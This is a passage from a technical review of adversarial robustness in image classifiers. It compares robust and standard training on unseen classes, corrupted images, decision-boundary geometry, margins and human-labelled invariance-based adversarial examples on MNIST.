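The three larger gains all came with lower accuracy on known classes. With deer held out, the subsampled region raised NCG accuracy from 0.355 to 0.417, but test accuracy fell from 0.643 to 0.482. The network labelled only 48.6% of its training images correctly, compared with 86.2% for TRADES. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels all its training images correctly, because each image is its own nearest neighbour. The drop in training accuracy therefore means that the network failed to fit the data, rather than becoming more like a nearest-neighbour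 classifier. With airplanes held out, the two methods had almost the same test accuracy, and TRADES had the higher NCG accuracy.

Poor fit is less of a problem on MNIST, where every network labelled at least 95% of test images correctly. The largest difference in the table is on this dataset. With ones held out, NCG accuracy was 0.376 for the subsampled region and 0.528 for TRADES. But the TRADES figures for MNIST are the best of three radii for each held-out digit. For ones, radius 4 gave 0.528, radius 2 gave 0.355, and radius 8 gave 0.259, which is lower than standard training. At radius 2 or 8, TRADES had lower NCG accuracy than the subsampled region for all six digits. Adapting the region to the data therefore worked better than a poorly chosen fixed radius, but not reliably better than the best one. Choosing the best radius this way also requires images of the held-out class, which would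 not be available for a truly unseen class.

By the nearest-neighbour standard, fixed balls clearly misplace the boundary in the two-dimensional example, and changing the region corrects it. The image results are mixed and don't isolate the effect of the region's shape. The regions were approximate and shrunken, and on colour images the networks often failed to fit them. A stronger test would compare regions of different shapes using networks with similar accuracy on known classes, and choose the radius and shrinkage factor without using the held-out class.

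## Corrupted images, where the right label is known

Corrupted images keep their true label, so experimenters can check a network's prediction against both that label and the nearest neighbour's. This lets them test whether agreeing with the nearest neighbour makes the network more accurate, whereas experiments with unseen classes measure only how often the network agrees.

### Agreement on corrupted images

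Yang and colleagues trained networks on all the classes of a dataset and tested them on corrupted images. They used 18 kinds of corruption for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 15 for ImageNet-100, all at five strengths, for a total of 255 sets of images. For each set they measured NCG accuracy, which is agreement with the nearest neighbour.

In pixel space, TRADES with a radius of 2 had higher NCG accuracy than standard training on all 255 sets. Its accuracy was on average 1.35 times as high on CIFAR-10, 1.36 times on CIFAR-100 and 1.66 times on ImageNet-100. The sets aren't independent, because they contain altered copies of the same test images, labelled by the same few networks. Still, the effect of robust training clearly isn't limited to unseen classes.

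Most of the effect disappeared in feature space, where the ratios were 1.00, 1.07 and 1.09, and the TRADES network was ahead on only 42 of 90 sets on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained. Adversarial training gave higher NCG accuracy than standard training on 88 of 90 sets with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, on 86 with a radius of 0.5, and on only 51 with a radius of 0.25, where the average difference was zero. At radius 1, NCG accuracy rose by 0.18 on average and roughly tripled, which implies that the standard network matched the nearest label only about 10% of the time. The standard network that Yang and colleagues trained themselves matched it on 22% to 34% of images with Gaussian noise, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

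### Does agreement make a network more accurate?

Predictions that match the nearest neighbour are more often correct. These are the results for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, in pixel space:

| Noise level | Standard: accuracy | Standard: accuracy if matching / not matching | Standard: NCG accuracy | TRADES: accuracy | TRADES: accuracy if matching / not matching | TRADES: NCG accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
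| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.38 |

For the TRADES networks, the difference was statistically significant on 84 of 90 sets for CIFAR-10, 88 of 90 for CIFAR-100 and 60 of 75 for ImageNet-100.

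Distance could explain this if images close to the training data were both easier to classify and more likely to match. To control for it, Yang and colleagues sorted the images of each corruption type into five groups by distance and repeated the test within each group. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy was significantly higher on matching images for all 18 corruption types in the nearest group and for 14 in the farthest. On CIFAR-100, it was higher for all 18 types in every group. The link was weakest on ImageNet-100, where it held for 9 of 15 types in the nearest group and 3 in the farthest.

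Yang and colleagues suggest that high NCG accuracy may be desirable because it can encourage correct predictions on corrupted data. But the link would arise even if a network took no account of its nearest neighbours. There is only one way for two labels to be right, and many ways for them to be wrong, so two labels that agree are more likely to be right. Suppose the network is right on a share $a$ of images, the nearest-neighbour label is right on a share $q$, and their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Then

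$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)(1-q)/9}.$$

At the strongest noise, $a$ is 0.68 for TRADES. If $q$ is 0.35, roughly its value on clean test images, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.91 on matching images and 0.60 on the others. The measured accuracies are 0.77 and 0.63, a smaller gap than this coincidence alone would produce.

Multiplying the table's NCG accuracy by its accuracy on matching images gives the share of all images on which the network and the nearest neighbour are both right. The remaining matches are shared mistakes. At the strongest noise, where TRADES makes the network more accurate, it raises NCG accuracy by 16 percentage points, and about 15 of them are correct matches. At the mildest noise, where TRADES makes the network less accurate, it raises NCG accuracy by 6 points, and about 5 of them are shared mistakes. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern.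 This suggests that higher agreement is often a by-product of higher accuracy rather than its cause.

A clearer counterexample comes from feature space, where the TRADES network matched the nearest neighbour's label on 83% of CIFAR-10 images at the strongest Gaussian noise but labelled only 31% correctly. In these experiments, the classifier and the nearest-neighbour rule both use features that the noise has already distorted, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

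The table also shows how much a comparison can depend on the strength of the corruption. Standard training is 5 points more accurate than TRADES at the first noise level and 8 points less accurate at the second. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns more generally that one model's advantage over another may not hold under even a slightly stronger shift of the same type.

### Corruptions that bring images closer

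Corruption can move an image farther from the training data or closer to it. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest training image is 9.21. The strongest Gaussian noise raises this average to 10.58, but the strongest fog lowers it to 6.50 and the strongest contrast reduction to 3.44.

These corruptions change the images a great deal. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that the average distance between a corrupted image and its clean version is 10.20 for the strongest fog and 9.51 for the strongest loss of contrast, compared with 5.34 for the strongest noise. Lowering the contrast moves all the pixel values towards a similar grey, so the result is far from the original photograph but close to any plain training picture of similar brightness, whatever that picture shows.

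This complicates another finding of Yang and colleagues, that NCG accuracy falls with distance on corrupted images as it does on unseen classes. They pooled the corruption types for this comparison, so the nearest group probably contains many foggy and low-contrast images, and the farthest many noisy ones. The decline may partly reflect the type of corruption rather than distance.

It also means that some low-contrast images may lie inside the training balls, since an average distance of 3.44 is not far above the TRADES radius of 2. The check that found almost no images within the empirical robust radius covered only unseen classes. If a low-contrast cat falls inside the ball around a plain picture of a ship, a classifier that meets the robustness requirement must label the cat as a ship.

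The ImageNet-100 distances are harder to interpret. Clean test images are on average 59 from the nearest training image, but the mildest JPEG compression and the mildest Gaussian noise each raise this to 164. By the triangle inequality, mild compression would have to move images by at least 105 on average. On CIFAR-10, it moves them by only 1.59 and leaves the distance to the nearest training image almost unchanged. Stronger noise lowers the ImageNet-100 distance to 152 but raises the CIFAR-10 distance.

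Yang and colleagues do not explain the jump, but a difference in how the clean and corrupted images were scaled or cropped could produce it. If the corrupted images and the training images were prepared differently, many nearest-neighbour labels could also be wrong. The ratio of 1.66 depends on those labels, so the two CIFAR collections provide better evidence.

### Where robust training helps and where it hurts

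Whatever its effect on agreement, robust training can make a network more accurate on corrupted images if the radius is small. Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different $\ell_2$ radii and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, averaged over five strengths. A radius of 0 is standard training:

| Corruption | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
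| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy is highest at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, and there is no gain at a radius of 1. Accuracy also falls with larger $\ell_\infty$ balls, from 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 to 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using the test corruptions, which could exaggerate the gain, but they arrived at the same $\ell_2$ radius when they used four other corruption types.

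Among the networks that Yang and colleagues borrowed, by contrast, a radius of 0.25 hardly changed average NCG accuracy and a radius of 1 increased it strongly. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that accuracy on corrupted images improves most at radii too small to raise NCG accuracy much.

Training within a ball of radius 0.1 helps against random noise that moves an image by 5 because little of that noise points towards the decision boundary. Noise of length 5.34 spread over 3,072 values has a standard deviation of about 0.096 in any single direction, including the direction of the nearest boundary. If that boundary is flat and 0.1 away, the noise carries the image across it 15% of the time, compared with 2% if it is 0.2 away. Real boundaries aren't flat, but Kireev and colleagues think a similar mechanism may explain much of the improvement.

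Fog and loss of contrast change all the pixels in a coordinated way, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Even a radius of 0.01 reduced accuracy on both, plausibly because robust training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns, and low contrast makes every pattern faint.

Robust training at a small radius also improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training with $\ell_2$ balls reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 16.6% to 10.5%.

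On larger photographs the benefit is slight or absent. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-100, training with the best $\ell_2$ radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Accuracy fell slightly under the mildest corruption and rose by 2.5 points under the strongest. An earlier paper, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), reported that ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training could make ImageNet networks much less accurate under corruption, especially fog and loss of contrast. Kireev and colleagues attribute such results to using existing robust networks without adjusting the radius.

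In recent work, training with a large radius still raises error on corrupted images. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) trained an ImageNet network with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.03. Its average error on corrupted images was 71.4%, compared with 58.1% for the standard network, which did better for most types and strengths of corruption. Error on clean images also rose, from 20.9% to 32.2%, so most of the increase on corrupted images is consistent with a general loss of accuracy rather than a specific weakness to corruption.

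### Evidence from many robust classifiers

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 706 robust classifiers on shifted images, which were either corrupted or drawn from variant datasets with the same classes. A TRADES network for CIFAR-10 fell from 84.9% accuracy on ordinary test images to 66.5% on shifted ones, and the most robust network fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. For most types of shift, a robust classifier's accuracy on ordinary images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones well. Under Gaussian noise, a straight-line fit to ordinary accuracy explains about 80% of the variation in shifted accuracy between robust CIFAR-10 networks, but almost none between standard networks, whose figures come from an earlier study.

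They also attacked the shifted images. Across all shifts, the share of CIFAR-10 images that robust networks labelled correctly under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points. It fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under loss of contrast, but usually by only 8 to 12 under noise, though one method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise. The stability of predictions around ordinary images therefore carries over to some corruptions much better than to others.

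A classifier can be accurate far outside the usual norm balls without being robust inside them. Two networks designed for corrupted images, one of them from Kireev and colleagues, were more accurate on the shifted data than the robust networks, at 83.5% and 80.3%. But they withstood attacks of the usual size on at most 1% of ordinary test images.

Newer forms of adversarial training have made little difference to average accuracy under corruption. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports a gain of 0.57 points over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Larger models may help more, even without norm-ball training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues found that across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of about 13 points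 in the rate at which altered images caused new mistakes. That rate is an average over six kinds of alteration, including the standard corruptions.

Training on altered images usually improves accuracy on corrupted images more than training within norm balls does. AugMix, for example, blends several altered copies of each training image. In CIFAR-10 tests by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix with an added penalty for inconsistent predictions reached 88.6%, compared with 83.4% for training within the best $\ell_2$ ball. But the benefit depends on which alterations are used. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that further training on blurred images improved accuracy on blur but hardly changed it on noise, and that training on noise had the reverse effect.

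Training can also search for the worst case within a region that matches the corruption. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), training searches for the most damaging settings of a snow model, rather than the most damaging pixel changes within a norm ball. At the strongest level of snow, AugMix fell to about 55% accuracy, while networks trained with the snow model remained substantially more accurate.

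## Measurements of how far decision regions extend

Accuracy on unseen or corrupted images depends on which decision region each image falls into, but we can learn little from it about how far that region extends. Some researchers trace the boundary directly, and their results can seem to conflict. The region around a photograph of a goose may end after an invisibly small change in one direction but extend almost to a photograph of a dog in another.

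A decision region can be narrow in some directions and very long in others. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, answers "goose" when the first is below 0 and "dog" otherwise, and bases its confidence only on the first number. The point (−1, 0) is 1 away from the boundary. The second number can change without limit, so the classifier also answers "goose" at (−1, 100), with the same confidence, even though that point is only 2 away from a "dog" at (1, 100). An image network has thousands of input directions, and its regions can also be much longer in some directions than in others. Adversarial attacks look for the narrow directions, so finding the long ones takes a different search.

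### Moving towards another image without changing the prediction

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a search called Level Set Traversal (LST). A level set contains all the inputs for which a network assigns the same probability to a given class. LST starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a dog, while keeping the network's probability for "goose" high.

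The method relies on the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss for "goose" rises fastest. A small move at right angles to the gradient leaves that loss, and therefore the confidence, almost unchanged. If $x$ is the current image, $x_t$ the target and $g$ the gradient at $x$, one round on ImageNet goes like this:

1. Find the difference between the target and the current image, $\Delta = x_t - x$.
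2. Remove the part of that difference that lies along the gradient:
$$\Delta_\perp = \Delta - \frac{\langle g, \Delta\rangle}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$
3. Move the image by 1% of $\Delta_\perp$.
4. Add a small correction that lowers the loss, changing no pixel value by more than 0.002. This makes up for any confidence lost because the level set curves.
5. Stop if the confidence is now more than 0.2 below its value at the source image. Otherwise start the next round, up to a limit of 400.

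In the two-number example, the gradient lies along the first number. The difference starts as (2, 100), the second step reduces it to (0, 100), and the goose moves to (−1, 1). After 400 rounds the goose is at (−1, 98.2), and the classifier is as confident as it was at the start.

In an image network, the second step removes very little, because the gradient is only one direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions (the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture). If nothing obstructed the path, the image would cover 1% of the remaining distance to its target in each round. In tests on a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the root-mean-square (RMS) difference between the image and its target was 0.141 per pixel value after 100 rounds. After 300 more rounds it was 0.008, compared with 0.007 for an unobstructed path. The small correction in the fourth step was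 essential, since without it the difference after 400 rounds was 0.093.

### How far the regions reach

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran LST on about 1,000 ImageNet images, with five random targets each, and on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers had trained the robust networks within $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

LST can follow a bent path, but confidence usually stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image too. It collapsed even slightly beyond the end of that line. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like because such lines lead from one source towards images of any other class.

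Ordinary attacks don't reveal these connections. In one test, such an attack altered a photograph until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to the class of a second photograph. The median confidence in that class was high for both the altered photograph and the second one, but fell to nearly zero on the straight line between them.

To measure more than single lines, they took triangles with one corner at the source and the other two at LST outputs. They then calculated the share of each triangle where confidence in the source class was no more than a set amount below its value at the source:

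| Network | RMS difference from target | Confidence at source | Average confidence on lines | Average confidence in triangle | Share at most 0.1 below source | Share at most 0.3 below source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 51% | 54% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 79% | 88% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 67% | 73% |
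| ImageNet, DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 43% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, standard | 0.020 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 0.857 | 81% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, TRADES | 0.109 | 0.745 | 0.878 | 0.888 | 99% | 100% |

The robust ResNet-50 kept high confidence over much more of the triangle than the standard one. The shares may understate the difference, because they may include points on the two lines from the source, where confidence was already high. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 evenly spaced points per triangle, which fits a grid with 11 points on each side. Such a grid has 21 points on those two lines. If the shares include all 21, the standard network was confident at about 28% of the other points and the robust one at about 69%.

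Part of the gap could arise because LST stopped farther from the targets on the robust network, leaving the triangle's corners closer to the source, where high confidence is easier to maintain. When Balasubramanian and colleagues stopped LST after only 100 rounds on the standard ResNet-50, that network's share rose from 51% to 88%. But distance doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. After 200 rounds, LST's outputs differed from their targets by 0.052 on the standard network and 0.029 on the robust one, yet the standard network's share was still lower, at 65% compared with 79%.

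The CIFAR-10 comparison is weaker. The TRADES outputs were more than five times as far from their targets as the standard network's, and no test with equal distances is available. The threshold also depends on the starting confidence, so a typical point counts towards the first share if its confidence is above about 0.65 for TRADES, but above 0.89 for the standard network. Average confidence in the triangle doesn't depend on that threshold, and it differed by only 0.03 between the two networks.

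The pattern doesn't hold for every architecture. For DeiT-S, a vision transformer, adversarial training reduced the share from 67% to 43% at the stricter threshold and increased it slightly at the looser one. The LST outputs for the robust version also contained visible traces of the source image. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive far outside the training balls, but their ImageNet evidence comes mainly from one ResNet-50.

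The network's labels in these regions also conflict with nearest-neighbour labels. The CIFAR-10 outputs for TRADES were on average about 6.0 from their targets in $\ell_2$ distance, whereas a typical test image is 9.21 from the nearest training image. If the target were a training image, it would therefore often be the output's nearest neighbour, yet the network still assigns the output to the source class. This is consistent with the higher NCG accuracy of robust networks on unseen classes, because that accuracy was measured on natural images, whereas LST searches for images that keep the wrong label.

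Balasubramanian and colleagues judged by eye and by computed image similarity that the outputs looked like their targets, without collecting labels from a panel of people. This judgement is convincing for the standard ResNet-50, whose outputs were nearly identical to the targets. It is less certain for robust networks, especially DeiT-S. More rounds might bring the robust networks' outputs closer to the targets, because LST generally takes more steps on these networks.

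### Where the boundary is closest

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, measures the distance from an image to the decision boundary in the directions where the boundary is close. For each image, an attack finds the shortest perturbation it can that changes the label while keeping every pixel value valid. Each later attack does the same, but its perturbation must be at right angles to all the earlier ones. This continues until there are 50 directions, roughly in order of increasing distance to the boundary.

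The main test used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially at a radius of 0.5. Both networks labelled all 100 images correctly. Paiton and colleagues report accuracy after moving the images by set $\ell_2$ distances in the first ten directions. Dividing those figures by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of images that keep their label:

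| Distance moved | Standard, closest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Robust, closest direction | Robust, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary much farther away, often well beyond the training radius, but the robust regions are still narrow in some directions. Even in the tenth direction, a move of 2 changes the label of 81% of the images. A move of this size is less than a quarter of the typical distance to the nearest training image.

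The boundary also stays fairly close between these directions. For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of the directions. As they included more directions, the distance grew smoothly and at a decreasing rate, and it varied less for the robust network. They excluded boundary points with invalid pixel values, which left at least 60% of the robust network's samples and 40% of the standard network's. The excluded points may still be close to the image, because darkening a black pixel even slightly makes its value invalid.

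They also measured curvature, which describes how sharply the boundary bends. This requires a smooth network, so they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative. They used 50 of the images, with ten directions each. Standard networks' boundaries tended to bend away from the nearby image. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter both close to images and at points between two test images, with a stronger effect close to images.

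A decision boundary that is flat near an image may curve farther away. A surface with curvature $\kappa$ in some direction departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa s^2/2$ after a sideways distance $s$. If $\kappa$ stays at 0.01, the departure is 0.005 at a distance of 1 and 0.32 at a distance of 8, but measuring the curvature at one point doesn't show whether it stays constant.

The 50 directions show that the boundary isn't just a few flat surfaces. In a linear classifier with ten classes, the region of one class has at most nine flat sides, so the search could find at most nine directions at right angles to one another before every remaining direction ran parallel to all the sides. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, even for the robust network, and stopped only because they had set that limit.

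They also recorded which classes lay across the boundary in these directions and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is higher when the classes are more evenly represented. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, but fell from 1.72 to 1.59 for birds and from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. On a larger network, WideResNet-70, it rose for only six classes, and the average increase was less than half as large. With only ten images per class, small differences could easily be due to chance, so the general tendency is more convincing than any single class's result.

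These measurements cover only the input space near natural images, so they don't show which classes' decision regions border each other in remote parts of the space, where images of an unseen class may lie.

### More margin than robustness requires

A region can also extend farther than robustness requires. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define the margin of an image $x$ in a direction $v$ of length 1 as the distance to the boundary along the line through $x$:

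$$m(x,v) = \min\{|a| : x + av \text{ lies on the decision boundary}\}.$$

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022) that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary in certain adversarial directions. This lowers accuracy on clean images, because a region that extends too far includes images that belong to neighbouring classes. They proposed helper-based adversarial training, which limits the increase in margin by adding deliberately mislabelled examples.

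Liang and colleagues attribute much of the excess to using one radius for every example. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with increasing radii, and accuracy under attack rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. In their explanation, a large radius moves examples near the boundary into another class's region, so the network has to shift the boundary too far. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but they don't show where the boundary moved.

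*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) gives an example with three input dimensions, taken from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Two classes form noisy rings around the same vertical axis, in parallel planes at different heights. A small network with standard training labels every point correctly, but only 56% under attack. Adversarial training raises accuracy under attack to 77% and lowers clean accuracy to 92%. It also lets a point move up or down indefinitely without changing its predicted label. The robust network presumably separates the rings mainly by size rather than height, and noise makes some points ambiguous by size.

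By the nearest-neighbour standard, this places the boundary wrongly at great heights. Let class A be a ring of radius $a$ at height 0, and class B a ring of radius $b$ at height $c > 0$. For a point at distance $r$ from the axis and height $h$, the squared distances to the two rings differ by

$$d_B^2 - d_A^2 = (r-b)^2 - (r-a)^2 + c^2 - 2ch.$$

As $h$ increases, this difference decreases without bound, so class B is nearer for all large enough $h$. The network is robust near the data, but directly above ring A it still returns A at all of these heights, which is a mistake.

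Robust training can avoid this mistake. Yi and colleagues estimate the surface on which the data lie and measure how far each adversarial perturbation runs along it. In each batch, they train on perturbed versions of the half of the examples whose perturbations run farthest along the surface and on clean versions of the rest. In the ring example, this method kept the vertical margin finite and reached 96% accuracy on clean points and 79% under attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and slightly improved accuracy under attack, but they didn't measure margins there.

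### What the methods can detect

Neither method measures a region's volume, because each examines only a small, selected part of the input space. LST checks lines and two-dimensional triangles in ImageNet's 150,528-dimensional input space. Paiton and colleagues examine 50 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, chosen because the decision boundary is close in them. A region could fill most of every triangle that LST examines and still occupy a negligible share of the surrounding space, because small reductions in its width along thousands of directions multiply into a large reduction in volume.

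LST tends to underestimate how far a region reaches, whereas attacks tend to overestimate the distance to its closest edge. Every LST output is an input at which the network has the measured confidence, so a successful search proves that the region reaches that far. But if the search stops early, it may miss a better path.

Gradients can also become uninformative away from the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that networks trained long past their best test loss often had gradients close to zero there, many of them zero to the computer's precision. A simple one-step gradient attack then became much worse at measuring the boundary around points not close to the training data, and the paper recommends a different attack there. LST also uses gradients, though it checks the network's confidence after every move, so a poor gradient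 can stop the search early but can't make an output appear more confident than it is.

The measurements mostly agree where they overlap. Paiton and colleagues find that adversarial training moves the boundary away from natural images. On robust networks, LST also stops farther from its targets, as expected if the targets' own regions had grown. The findings of long regions and nearby boundaries are also compatible, because LST follows directions that preserve the prediction, while attacks follow directions that change it.

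Reducing excess margin may not shorten the long regions. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network from Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, whose training method is meant to reduce excess margin, and got almost the same results as for the TRADES network. The RMS difference from the target was 0.113, compared with 0.109 for TRADES, and average confidence in the triangles was 0.873, compared with 0.888. In both networks, confidence was no more than 0.1 below its value at the source over more than 99% of the triangle.

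## Human judgements of inputs that robust classifiers treat as unchanged

When a photograph of a goose is gradually changed into a photograph of a dog, a classifier may keep predicting "goose" until the image is almost identical to the photograph of the dog. By human judgement, these predictions are wrong only from the point where people stop seeing a goose, and finding that point requires human labels. The main studies that collected such labels altered images until people labelled them differently, then checked whether robust classifiers' predictions also changed.

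### Balls that reach past a change of meaning

Robustness within a norm ball can require a classifier to keep the same prediction even when the meaning of the input changes, which is called excessive invariance. For example, if a change of size 0.25 turns an image of a 3 into a 5, a classifier that returns "3" everywhere in a ball of radius 0.3 around the original image misclassifies the 5.

Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image it labels correctly, $\mathcal{O}$ the human labelling oracle and $\bot$ its garbage class. The altered image $x^*$ then satisfies

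$$f(x^*) = f(x),\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\},\qquad \|x^*-x\| \le \epsilon.$$

An ordinary adversarial example has the opposite effect: the prediction changes and the meaning doesn't.

One classifier can make both errors. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, where a point's class is the sphere it lies on. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten coordinates. It labels nearly all random test points correctly, but an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, shrinking the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarging the others, until the prediction changes although the class doesn't.

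### Changing what a digit shows

Both papers tested MNIST digits, because only on that dataset had researchers achieved robustness at large radii. One type of alteration limits the number of changed pixels, known as the $\ell_0$ distance. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of other digits.
2. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
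3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to pick the most plausible result.

The alterations changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For $\ell_\infty$, the algorithm instead blends the image towards a similar digit of another class, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. Neither procedure uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test every network.

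Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Jacobsen and colleagues report success rates of 55% for $\ell_0$ and 21% for $\ell_\infty$, but they also write that only 48 and 14 of 100 images, respectively, met the 70% criterion. The higher figures may include images for which a new label was only the most common answer, because they used that looser criterion to select images for testing the classifiers.

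Tramèr and colleagues also tried an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. The algorithm succeeded 37% of the time, while one of them succeeded 88% of the time by editing digits by hand within the same limit. The automatic search therefore misses many changes of meaning that fit inside a ball of this size.

The table shows how often three of their networks matched the new human label on the images where it had changed:

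| Alteration | Standard training | Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3 | Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, about 26 pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The samples are small. Only 21 images were successful at 0.3, so the 33% for standard training is seven images. The comparison also depends on which standard network is used. In the paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the standard network matched people on only 54% of the $\ell_0$ images and none of the $\ell_\infty$ images, so the network trained with $\ell_\infty$ balls did no worse.

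Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same architecture and $\ell_\infty$ radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks agreed less often with people about the altered digits, and even networks trained with radii below 0.1 agreed less often than those given standard training.

They also tested a certified network, which comes with a proof that it gives at least 87% of test images their original label under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave on only 63%. On the images edited by hand, the match was 12%. People had changed their label on 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so a classifier that always kept the original label would have matched them about as often. The proof is valid, but if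 an image's meaning changes inside a certified ball, the label it guarantees is wrong for the altered image.

Some of these errors lie outside the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 withstood only 6% of ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it was more likely than a standard network to miss changes of that size that altered an image's meaning. The images were only 0.3 or 0.4 from the originals, so the experiment doesn't establish how the network labels much more distant inputs.

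### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a norm ball can't prevent both errors. The argument has four steps:

1. The correct label of an image is the one people would give it.
2. Every image $x$ with label $y$ has a smallest alteration that gives it another proper label. The size of that alteration is
$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y,\bot\}\}.$$
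3. Pixel distance doesn't match human judgement, so some images that people also label $y$ are farther from $x$ than $\epsilon^*(x)$.
4. If the radius is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains an image with another meaning, and a robust classifier must mislabel it. If the radius is smaller, the ball leaves out images that still show $y$, and the classifier may mislabel those.

In the last step, too large a radius forces an error, while too small a radius only permits one, because a classifier that matched human labels everywhere would still satisfy the small-radius requirement. The argument therefore proves that robustness within a ball is not enough, but not that training at a small radius causes excessive invariance. That claim rests on the MNIST measurements.

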